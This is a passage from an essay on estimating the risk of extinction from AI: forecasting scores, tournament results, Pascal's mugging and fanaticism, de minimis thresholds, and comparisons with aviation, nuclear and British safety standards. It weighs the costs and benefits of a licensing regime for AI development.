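In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, both sides thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. So the best precedents are for the question on which the two sides mostly agree, whether such AI will arrive, and most of the difficulty lies in the other two, control and survival. Seeing this would still be useful to a legislator, who could then question her advisers about those two instead of comparing their overall estimates.

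A single chain also covers only one route to disaster. A scenario in which terrorists use an obedient AI to make a weapon would need a separate chain, and a complete estimate would have to add up the routes without counting any overlap twice. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that people rarely say which route they mean. He uses a standard formula that multiplies a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. The exposure is, at most, all human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, but the hazard is just "AI", which he considers too imprecise. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses an attempt by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman to classify the ways AI might kill everyone. Such a classification at least gives forecasters separate things to estimate.

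### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a prediction if her earlier ones turned out well. Measuring that record requires a score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so confident mistakes score very badly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

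Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, $p$. G does the same unless $p is below a floor, $\varepsilon$, of 1%, in which case G gives 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

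G's mistakes barely affect the average score, because they occur on only 1% of the questions and are small in absolute terms. On a question where $p$ is below the floor, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by $(\varepsilon - p)^2$. Averaged over all questions, the gap is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon - p)^2 \, dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3},$$

or about 0.0000003 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Under the logarithmic score it is roughly $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025. Meanwhile luck moves the scores far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so an average over $N$ forecasts fluctuates by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For the gap to stand out, $N$ has to be on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ with the logarithmic score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ with the Brier score. That means around a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of rare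 risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The conclusion is too strong because the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so chance affects their scores separately. If both answer the same questions, as contestants in a tournament do, most of the effect of chance cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Around 1,000 of those questions would have true probabilities below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of those 1,000 events will happen, but only about five would.

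Nobody answers 100,000 questions either, but an organiser who asks only about rare events needs just those 1,000. Even fewer questions are needed to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. If the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of asking 300 unrelated questions and seeing none of the events happen.

The organiser can't include 300 extinctions by AI. She would have to ask about dam failures, epidemics and coups instead, and assume that skill at predicting those carries over. The scoring argument therefore depends on the lack of a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor make that point separately, and more convincingly. They argue that a superb record of predicting elections would persuade nobody that aliens were about to land.

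### Whether the errors run upwards

If nobody can correct the estimates, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who believe it. In AI safety circles, giving a high probability of catastrophe can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting attracts people worried about existential risk, so superforecasters may be a biased sample too.

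The logarithmic score could add to this. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, so anyone with a range of estimates has reason to report a figure towards the top of it. Suppose she finds probabilities of one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally plausible. To get the best expected score, she should report their mean, 0.34%, although her middle estimate is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle estimate may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief.

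The mean is still the right figure to use for a decision, though. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, show that one can always condense a range of probabilities into a single estimate. Someone who gives those three views equal weight should assign the event a probability of 0.34%, so I don't think this counts as bias. But her answer depends almost entirely on whether 1% belonged among the three views.

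A better argument that the estimates are biased upward comes from what titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years at 5%, because 99% confidence in anything feels arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so that answer is 700 times too high. Some of the AI researchers who answered 5% after barely thinking about the subject may have reasoned the same way.

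But titotal also lists biases that lower estimates. People expect the future to resemble the present, and they avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out underestimates because, they say, advocates of restrictions rely on high figures, so those are the figures that need defending.

That is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the risk small. They go further and say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that if nobody can forecast extinction by AI, nobody can know that restrictions would make it more likely. They also imply a number themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than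 they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that a government that rushes a technology and one that regulates it are both betting on guesses about benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated ones of whichever official has to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible risk. Such policies are attractive if they exist, but a legislature would still have to take the high estimates seriously to judge whether the policies are enough if the risk is high.

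### What happened when forecasters could be checked

Some questions from the 2022 tournament can now be scored, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it is, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

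Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to prefer the superforecasters' extinction estimates if one had to use any. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the existing trend. Most importantly, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction.

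A survey at the start of 2025 collected forecasts from a much more worried group of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave over a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts for the year were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and on a very hard mathematics test, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. However, they expected the public to become far more concerned about technology than it has.

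In 2026, two forecasts for the end of the year began to look too low within months. Both concerned the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel predicted how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

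Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, had a similar experience. In January she predicted that by December AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By early March a new Claude model was already measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended forecasting such milestones instead of extinction because people can check them, which is still possible but harder than it was in 2024.

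These results are a reason to doubt low estimates that assume slow progress. They provide very little evidence about the other parts of Tokson's chain, because a forecaster could predict every test score correctly without knowing whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

### A probability and the confidence behind it

Critics raised the objection again in September 2026, after Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from the head of alignment science sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Her article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily these figures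 get distorted.

Gold and Shendruk object to a number given without any indication of how good it is. Intelligence agencies have the same problem and try to report both how likely something is and how confident their analysts are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" mixes up three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate would change with further investigation. They tested the distinction on 223 national security professionals, who judged scenarios such as a proposed hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. The professionals responded to each of the three independently of the probability.

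In standard decision theory, weak evidence doesn't matter once one has settled on a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it matters in politics, both because many people think a government shouldn't impose harm without solid evidence, however probable its suspicions, and because a government can often wait and find out more.

Two decisions by American presidents show how the risk of waiting affects whether leaders act on uncertain estimates. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, and George W. Bush decided not to strike. In the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the evidence was worse and the disagreement greater. The head of the CIA's team was 95% sure that bin Laden was in the suspected compound,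 while the agency's deputy director was 60% sure. Barack Obama first asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 his officials had run out of ways to get it, and every month of delay gave the people in the compound another chance to leave, so he ordered the raid.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and rightly say that AI forecasts do badly on the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion. But they don't apply the remaining test, which decided the bin Laden case. More argument seems unlikely to help, since months of debate in the tournament changed almost nobody's mind. Research might help more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position, and for that reason joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety.

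How long a legislature can wait for such work depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and forecasts of that are also disputed. The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030, and transformative AI will arrive before then if Amodei is right about the pace of development.

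## What makes reasoning Pascalian, and whether the case for licensing is

A legislator who does not wait for better evidence has to act on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and critics will say that only the size of the stakes could have persuaded her. They usually compare her to Pascal, or to the victim of a "Pascal's mugging". The comparison can express several objections, some much easier to answer than others.

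### The wager and the mugging

Pascal's wager depends on the reward in heaven being infinite. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite number of hours spent in church. Pascal therefore needs no evidence that God exists, as long as his readers can't rule it out.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Other religions also promise eternal rewards, and some threaten Christians with punishment. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds a God of Atheism, who hides to test people's scepticism and torments anyone who believes anyway. If each of these gods has some probability above zero, every choice could bring infinite reward or punishment, and the calculation no longer favours going to church.

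The same problem can arise with finite rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a finite version called Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. In Bostrom's story, as Balfour summarises it in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Suppose the wallet holds ten coins and Pascal sees one chance in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) that the man will keep his word. A promise of $10^{17}$ coins is then worth 100 coins in expectation, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If he becomes more doubtful, the mugger raises the offer. Pascal could protect himself by lowering his credence as fast as the promise grows, but the mugger can easily add zeros, and it is hard to explain why each zero should make his story ten times less likely.

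In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" version of the many-gods objection. For all Pascal knows, someone round the next corner will reward him just as lavishly for keeping his wallet. The mugger has only drawn his attention to one remote possibility among many.

### Why some philosophers defend fanaticism

The mugging works on anyone who accepts fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that for any probability $\varepsilon > 0$, however tiny, and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ such that getting $V$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting $v$ for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to agree, since $V$ only needs to be larger than $v/\varepsilon$.

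Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, compares a certain $10^{20}$ units of value with a $10^{-20}$ chance of $10^{40}$ units. The two options have equal expected value, since $10^{-20} \times 10^{40} = 10^{20}$. If the units are lives, adding a single life to the larger prize makes the gamble the better choice under expected value theory, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Most people find this absurd, and Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats such conclusions as an apparent counterexample to the theory.

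Rejecting fanaticism has strange consequences too, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability $0.999$. Then he offers a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years on offer by ten and lowers her chance by only 0.1%, so she accepts them all. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket offers $10^{50{,}000}$ years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and she dies that night.

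If she was right to take every swap, fanaticism (which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness) is true. If she should have stopped somewhere, at that point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a 0.1% fall in the odds, which they call timidity. The only alternative is to deny that when A is better than B, and B better than C, A must be better than C.

Stopping seems less sensible when the prize is other people's lives than when it is more years for oneself, since a person might have enough years. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of winning a machine that saves 1,000 people. Replacing it with a machine that saves 10,000, but malfunctions 1% of the time and saves only 999, looks like a clear improvement. Suppose we make 1,000 such changes in total, each multiplying the number saved by ten and saving one fewer person in a malfunction, while the malfunction rate stays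 at 1%. The result is a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and a 90.1% chance of saving nobody. A timid theory can rank this no higher than the original raffle, although every change seemed to be an improvement.

Another argument for fanaticism uses a planet that nobody on Earth can affect. This is a small version of an example in Petra Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*. People on Earth can create one happy life for certain or take a 19% chance of creating ten. The distant planet will have no happy lives in exactly the cases where the gamble would pay off, and otherwise between one and nine, each number having a 9% chance. The totals for both planets together are:

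| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sure thing | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| With the gamble | 9% | 9% | 19% |

The gamble moves ten percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better for the universe as a whole. If events on an unreachable planet shouldn't affect a choice on Earth, the gamble is also better here. With a million possible numbers instead of nine, the same reasoning favours a gamble whose chance of success is barely above one in a million, and increasing the count further makes that chance as low as one likes.

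But Kosonen also shows that the two principles behind this argument contradict each other when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, likewise finds plausible principles both for and against fanaticism. Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, on which reasonable people may differ widely in how much weight they give to extreme long shots.

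A legislature can't wait for philosophers to resolve this, so a supporter of licensing is better off not relying on fanaticism. Wilkinson also warns the critics that people are poor judges of which probabilities are too small to matter. In experiments he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on one with a rate of one in a million, and many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one.

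### Thresholds, and how to slip under them

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a similar rule in 1714. Monton argues that a person's single life is too short for long shots to average out. Wilkinson thinks this argument works better for selfish choices than for moral ones, because how the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and across so many, even long shots eventually succeed.

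The main objection to a threshold is that anyone can get under it by dividing a risk into smaller ones. Suppose a government ignores any risk of death below one in a million, and a new chemical exposes ten million people to a risk of one in two million each. Each person's risk falls below the threshold, but together the risks amount to five expected deaths and a 99.3% chance that at least one person dies.

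Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, present this as a dilemma. If officials apply the threshold locally, they may ignore a death that is practically certain. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they need to know about every later exposure, including exposure to chemicals not yet introduced. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that thresholds have no place in a theory of how people ought to choose.

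Defenders can answer that one should add up the small risks first. A single drive without a seatbelt is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a lifetime of such drives is much more dangerous. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses this to explain why wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical. That seems right for seatbelts, where it's obvious which drives belong together. A more technical repair is to ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of this either brings back the fanatical conclusions or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

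An AI regulator would face this problem in practice. A 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a hundred years, is 0.05% a year. Divided equally among 50 new models a year, that is one in 100,000 per model. If each model's risk is then divided equally among a hundred ways it might kill everyone, each has a chance of one in ten million. An official who assessed these risks separately and ignored any below one in a million would ignore the entire 5%.

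### Whether 5% is a tiny probability

A critic who calls the case for licensing Pascalian may mean that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, that the probability has no proper basis, whatever its size, or that licensing has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. People often confuse these three complaints, and a reply to one can fail to answer another.

The complaint that the probability is too small is the weakest. Lewis proposes one in a million as a very cautious boundary, above which nobody should worry about falling for a Pascal's mugging. People already prepare for smaller risks, such as when pilots train for engine failure, which he estimates causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A 5% estimate is 50,000 times higher than his boundary, and even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is 3,800 times higher.

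Thing of Things asked people working on AI safety how likely extinction was within a decade. They answered 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. None of them put the chance at one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. Critics who attribute that argument to them misdescribe what they believe.

The complaint that the case for licensing is Pascalian does fit some people. A few participants in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by AI below one in a million. A legislator who shared their view and still wanted licensing to prevent extinction would be relying almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

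### Whether the estimate has a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on probabilities that can't be checked, even large ones. Their example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is an invented alien landing with a probability of 80%. Pascal asked people to reorganise their lives around a possibility they couldn't check, and on this reading, advocates of licensing ask the same of a whole country. Citing an estimate of 5%, or even 50%, doesn't answer the objection, because the estimates themselves are in dispute.

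Weak evidence can be a good reason to ignore a possibility. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too imprecise to fix a definite probability for something very improbable, and that people are then sometimes justified in rounding the probability down to zero. A bathroom scale marked in kilograms can't distinguish a grain of sand from nothing, and its owner loses little by treating both as zero. But the evidence about AI is too imprecise to distinguish a 0.01% chance of catastrophe from a 25% chance, so it gives a legislator no more reason to round down to zero than to round up to 25%.

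She could try to adjust the estimate for her doubt. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the experts' 5% is about right, and that the danger is otherwise negligible, her own estimate is 0.5%, which is still far from tiny. This won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because her one in ten is another guess. They also ask whether a government could persuade companies that benefit from openly released models to give up those models because of a speculative risk, which adjusting the estimate doesn't make easier.

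As Thing of Things points out, many AI developers say their product might kill everyone, while engineers who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would be baffled by the question. This is the best evidence that the worry isn't arbitrary, and it is a reason to investigate AI before batteries, but it doesn't help us choose between estimates of 5% and 0.1%. The essay's own estimate is 1%, offered only if someone insists on a number.

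The essay then argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction is enough to justify heavy-handed oversight. This concedes too much to the critics, because if uncertainty is enough by itself, the probability no longer matters. The argument then has the same form as Pascal's, who also needed only a possibility that his readers couldn't exclude. A supporter of licensing who wants to avoid the comparison has to say what evidence would persuade her that the risk was too low to justify it.

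### Whether the policy would make a difference

Elliott Thornley (2026) thinks both sides in the usual exchange are mistaken. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, he imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in return for a wallet. When his victim objects that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. His reply fails because the relevant probability is the chance that handing over the wallet will change the result, which is tiny however likely hell is.

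Thornley thinks people considering work on AI safety have a respectable chance of making a difference, since almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four acquaintances. Commenters on his essay separated the question of an individual's chances from the question of what a government should do. If the risk is high, the United States could probably do something substantial about it, but that doesn't mean an approval regime would substantially reduce the risk.

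In the notation of the flood example, the quantity at issue is $\Delta p$, and a 5% estimate limits it only from above. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dangerous model would come from a developer whom the law covers, a 20% chance that examiners would then recognise the danger, and a 30% chance that their refusal would hold without someone else building the same thing. Approval would avert 3% of the catastrophes:

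$$\Delta p = 0.05 \times (0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.0015.$$

That is 0.15%, or about one chance in 670, which is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. For $\Delta p$ to fall below one in a million, approval would have to avert fewer than one in 50,000 catastrophes. A critic could believe approval is that ineffective. If a foreign laboratory would always build the blocked model a few months later with the same result, the 30% falls to roughly zero, and so does $\Delta p$, whether the original estimate of catastrophe was 5% or 50%.

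The three factors are invented, and surveys about extinction don't cover them. A supporter of licensing has to defend them separately, with evidence about examiners, developers and foreign rivals.

She doesn't have to show that each examination is likely to save the world. Most examinations would change nothing, just as most pilots' briefings before take-off prevent no crash. A commenter on Thornley's essay argued that when many actions together lower the risk substantially, it would be foolish to refuse all of them because each contributes so little. Since the legislature votes on the regime as a whole, it should judge the combined effect of all the examinations.

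### Counting people who don't yet exist

None of these arguments depends on counting future generations. Suppose that mandatory approval delays useful medical AI, and 100,000 people die as a result. If extinction would kill eight billion people, approval would save as many lives in expectation as it loses when it reduces the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$ = 100,000 divided by eight billion, or one in 80,000. If the risk is 5%, approval would have to prevent one in 4,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

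The break-even point falls to one in a trillion when future people are included. If humanity could last another billion years, with ten billion people born in each century, extinction would prevent $10^{17}$ lives. Even if a legislator thought extinction almost impossible and approval almost useless, the calculation would still favour approval. The comparison with the mugging becomes fair at this point. Balfour constructs a new mugging in which the mugger exploits research on existential risk and on humanity's long-term potential.

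Philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring happy people into existence is a loss at all. But counting a large number of future people isn't fanatical by itself, because someone who expects approval to cut the risk by 0.15% can care about the distant future without relying on a tiny probability. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen similarly argues that ignoring very small probabilities protects people from Pascal's muggers but doesn't defeat the case for caring about the far future.

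A critic can therefore ask a supporter to redo the calculation counting only people now alive. If approval is still justified, the charge of fanaticism fails. If it isn't, the critic should next examine $\Delta p$, the reduction in risk. A supporter who needs to count $10^{17}$ future lives to justify approval on a one-in-a-billion risk reduction is asking the legislature to accept fanaticism, and most legislators would refuse if she said so explicitly.

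### Rival gods

A version of the many-gods objection applies to licensing, which might also bring a catastrophe closer, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful developer. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, another discussion of Thornley's essay, one reader objects that the mugger can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety can also do harm. The reader adds that most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but disagree about which ones.

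The many-gods objection defeats Pascal's wager because nobody has evidence that the Christian God is more likely than one who rewards atheists. Licensing could likewise prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely, but people can look for evidence of each, such as how quickly rivals copy a leading model or how often an approval process has held up a safety improvement. The two possibilities therefore needn't cancel out, but a supporter has to estimate both and subtract the risk licensing adds from the risk it removes.

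Suppose approval averts a catastrophe with probability 0.15% and causes one with probability 0.1%. The net reduction of 0.05% saves four million expected lives among people now living. If the two probabilities are swapped, approval loses four million expected lives. Including $10^{17}$ future people makes the gain or loss enormously larger, but it can't change whether approval produces a gain or a loss.

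## How ordinary safety regulation handles small probabilities

When critics call their reasoning Pascalian, supporters of licensing often reply that ordinary safety law acts on probabilities far below 5%. This is true for airliners, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, whose regulators publish their figures. But people who cite these figures in arguments about AI rarely mention what the figures measure or how seldom officials rely on them alone.

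### One in a billion per flight hour

The most quoted figure comes from aviation. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

British officials worked this out in the 1960s for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in ten million for system faults of every kind. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

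$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}.$$

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

A manufacturer needs an FAA certificate for each new type of airliner. Its engineers list the possible failures, grade them by severity, and often draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate the probability of the disaster. But that calculation is generally not enough. They also have to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't make the design acceptable. The FAA adds that its probability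 figures are not goals for the accident rate.

### Reactor goals that are not licensing rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. These goals are hard to apply to a reactor design, so in 1990 the commissioners endorsed a simpler benchmark, which is that a reactor's core should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe damage per year. The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark, the country could expect about one severely damaged core per century.

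The commissioners also decided in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Staff use the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether to order improvements at existing plants. An improvement that goes beyond "adequate protection" of the public must raise safety substantially and justify its cost.

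Congress required adequate protection in 1954 without defining it. Regulators began licensing commercial nuclear reactors long before anyone had a method for calculating their overall risk, which first became available in 1975. Until then, officials imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about their consequences, and required several layers of defence against them.

### What Britain will tolerate

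The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers from work in Great Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) limits a person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a business has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no higher than 1 in 5,000.

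That last figure came from politics as much as engineering. Parliament discussed reports on industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged that the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable after improvements. HSE turned their judgement into a general limit. For the one-in-a-million level, it pointed to the risks people accept from gas, electricity and air travel. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also has numerical targets for accidents. These targets derive from public inquiries and policy statements and have no legal force.

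HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. Inspectors mainly expect a business to follow established good practice, whatever its calculated risk. This framework still applies, and HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing it with no intention of changing the principles.

Some activities do need HSE's consent in advance, and not always because the measured risk is high. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities. According to the consultation document, deaths had been rare and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear sites, but the public wanted these companies licensed anyway. The rules took effect in 1996.

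### Setting AI beside these numbers

The British limits are the easiest to compare with estimates of AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, these give each person alive an annual risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600. The superforecasters' figure is half HSE's limit for the public but about 50 times the level it regards as broadly acceptable, so a factory posing that risk would have to keep looking for practicable ways to reduce it. The experts' figure is nearly four times the limit. HSE would in principle forbid an activity that dangerous, whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. However, HSE intended these figures as guidelines and developed them for industrial hazards that engineers broadly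 understand.

The aviation figure is much easier to misuse. The airliner standard of one in a billion per hour applies to each of an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the total risk from an airliner's systems is one in ten million per hour. At that rate, an airliner that flew for 78 years without landing would have nearly a 7% chance of a catastrophic failure. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is 0.38% over the same period, or about six in a billion per hour, so by this measure they consider AI safer than a certified aircraft. The comparison is absurd, since a crash kills a few hundred people and extinction kills everyone, but it is no more absurd than comparing "one in a billion" with "5%" without further explanation. A regulator also has to consider how much harm the event would do and what it would cost to prevent.

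### The sum for Americans now alive

American agencies make that comparison using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it mostly from people's choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each give up $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies currently use roughly that figure. Britain's HSE used about £1 million in 2001.

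At $13 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to about $4.4 × 10¹⁵. Suppose that an approval regime costs $50 billion a year, an assumed figure that has to cover everything from examiners' salaries to useful products that arrive late. The regime breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by

$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{L} = \frac{5 \times 10^{10}}{4.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx \frac{1}{90{,}000}.$$

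This leaves out foreigners, future generations and every disaster short of extinction. Whether a cut of 1 in 90,000 is possible depends on how much risk there is to remove. With the tournament's estimates spread evenly to 2100, the regime would have to remove the following share of the risk:

| Yearly cost | If the risk by 2100 is 0.38% | If the risk by 2100 is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2.3% | 0.3% |
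| $50 billion | 23% | 3% |
| $500 billion | impossible | 29% |

If an approval regime costs $500 billion a year, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should reject it even if it works perfectly, because on that estimate eliminating the entire risk to Americans is worth only about $215 billion a year. On the experts' estimate, it is worth about $1.7 trillion a year. If the regime costs $5 billion a year, the disagreement hardly matters, because both groups should support it as long as it removes at least one-fortieth of the risk. A legislature therefore has to decide which group is right only if it is considering an expensive regime.

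Averting even 3% of catastrophes is not a trivial requirement. Approval averted that share in the earlier worked example. A regime that effective is worth about $51 billion a year under the experts' estimate, almost exactly its cost in the middle row of the table, and about $6 billion a year under the superforecasters' estimate.

The answer also depends on when the risk falls. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk fell within the next 20 years, a $50 billion regime would have to remove only 6% of it to justify its cost. If nearly all of it fell after 2050, the same regime would achieve little for decades, unless examiners learned something in the early years that they needed later.

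### Two economic arguments for spending more

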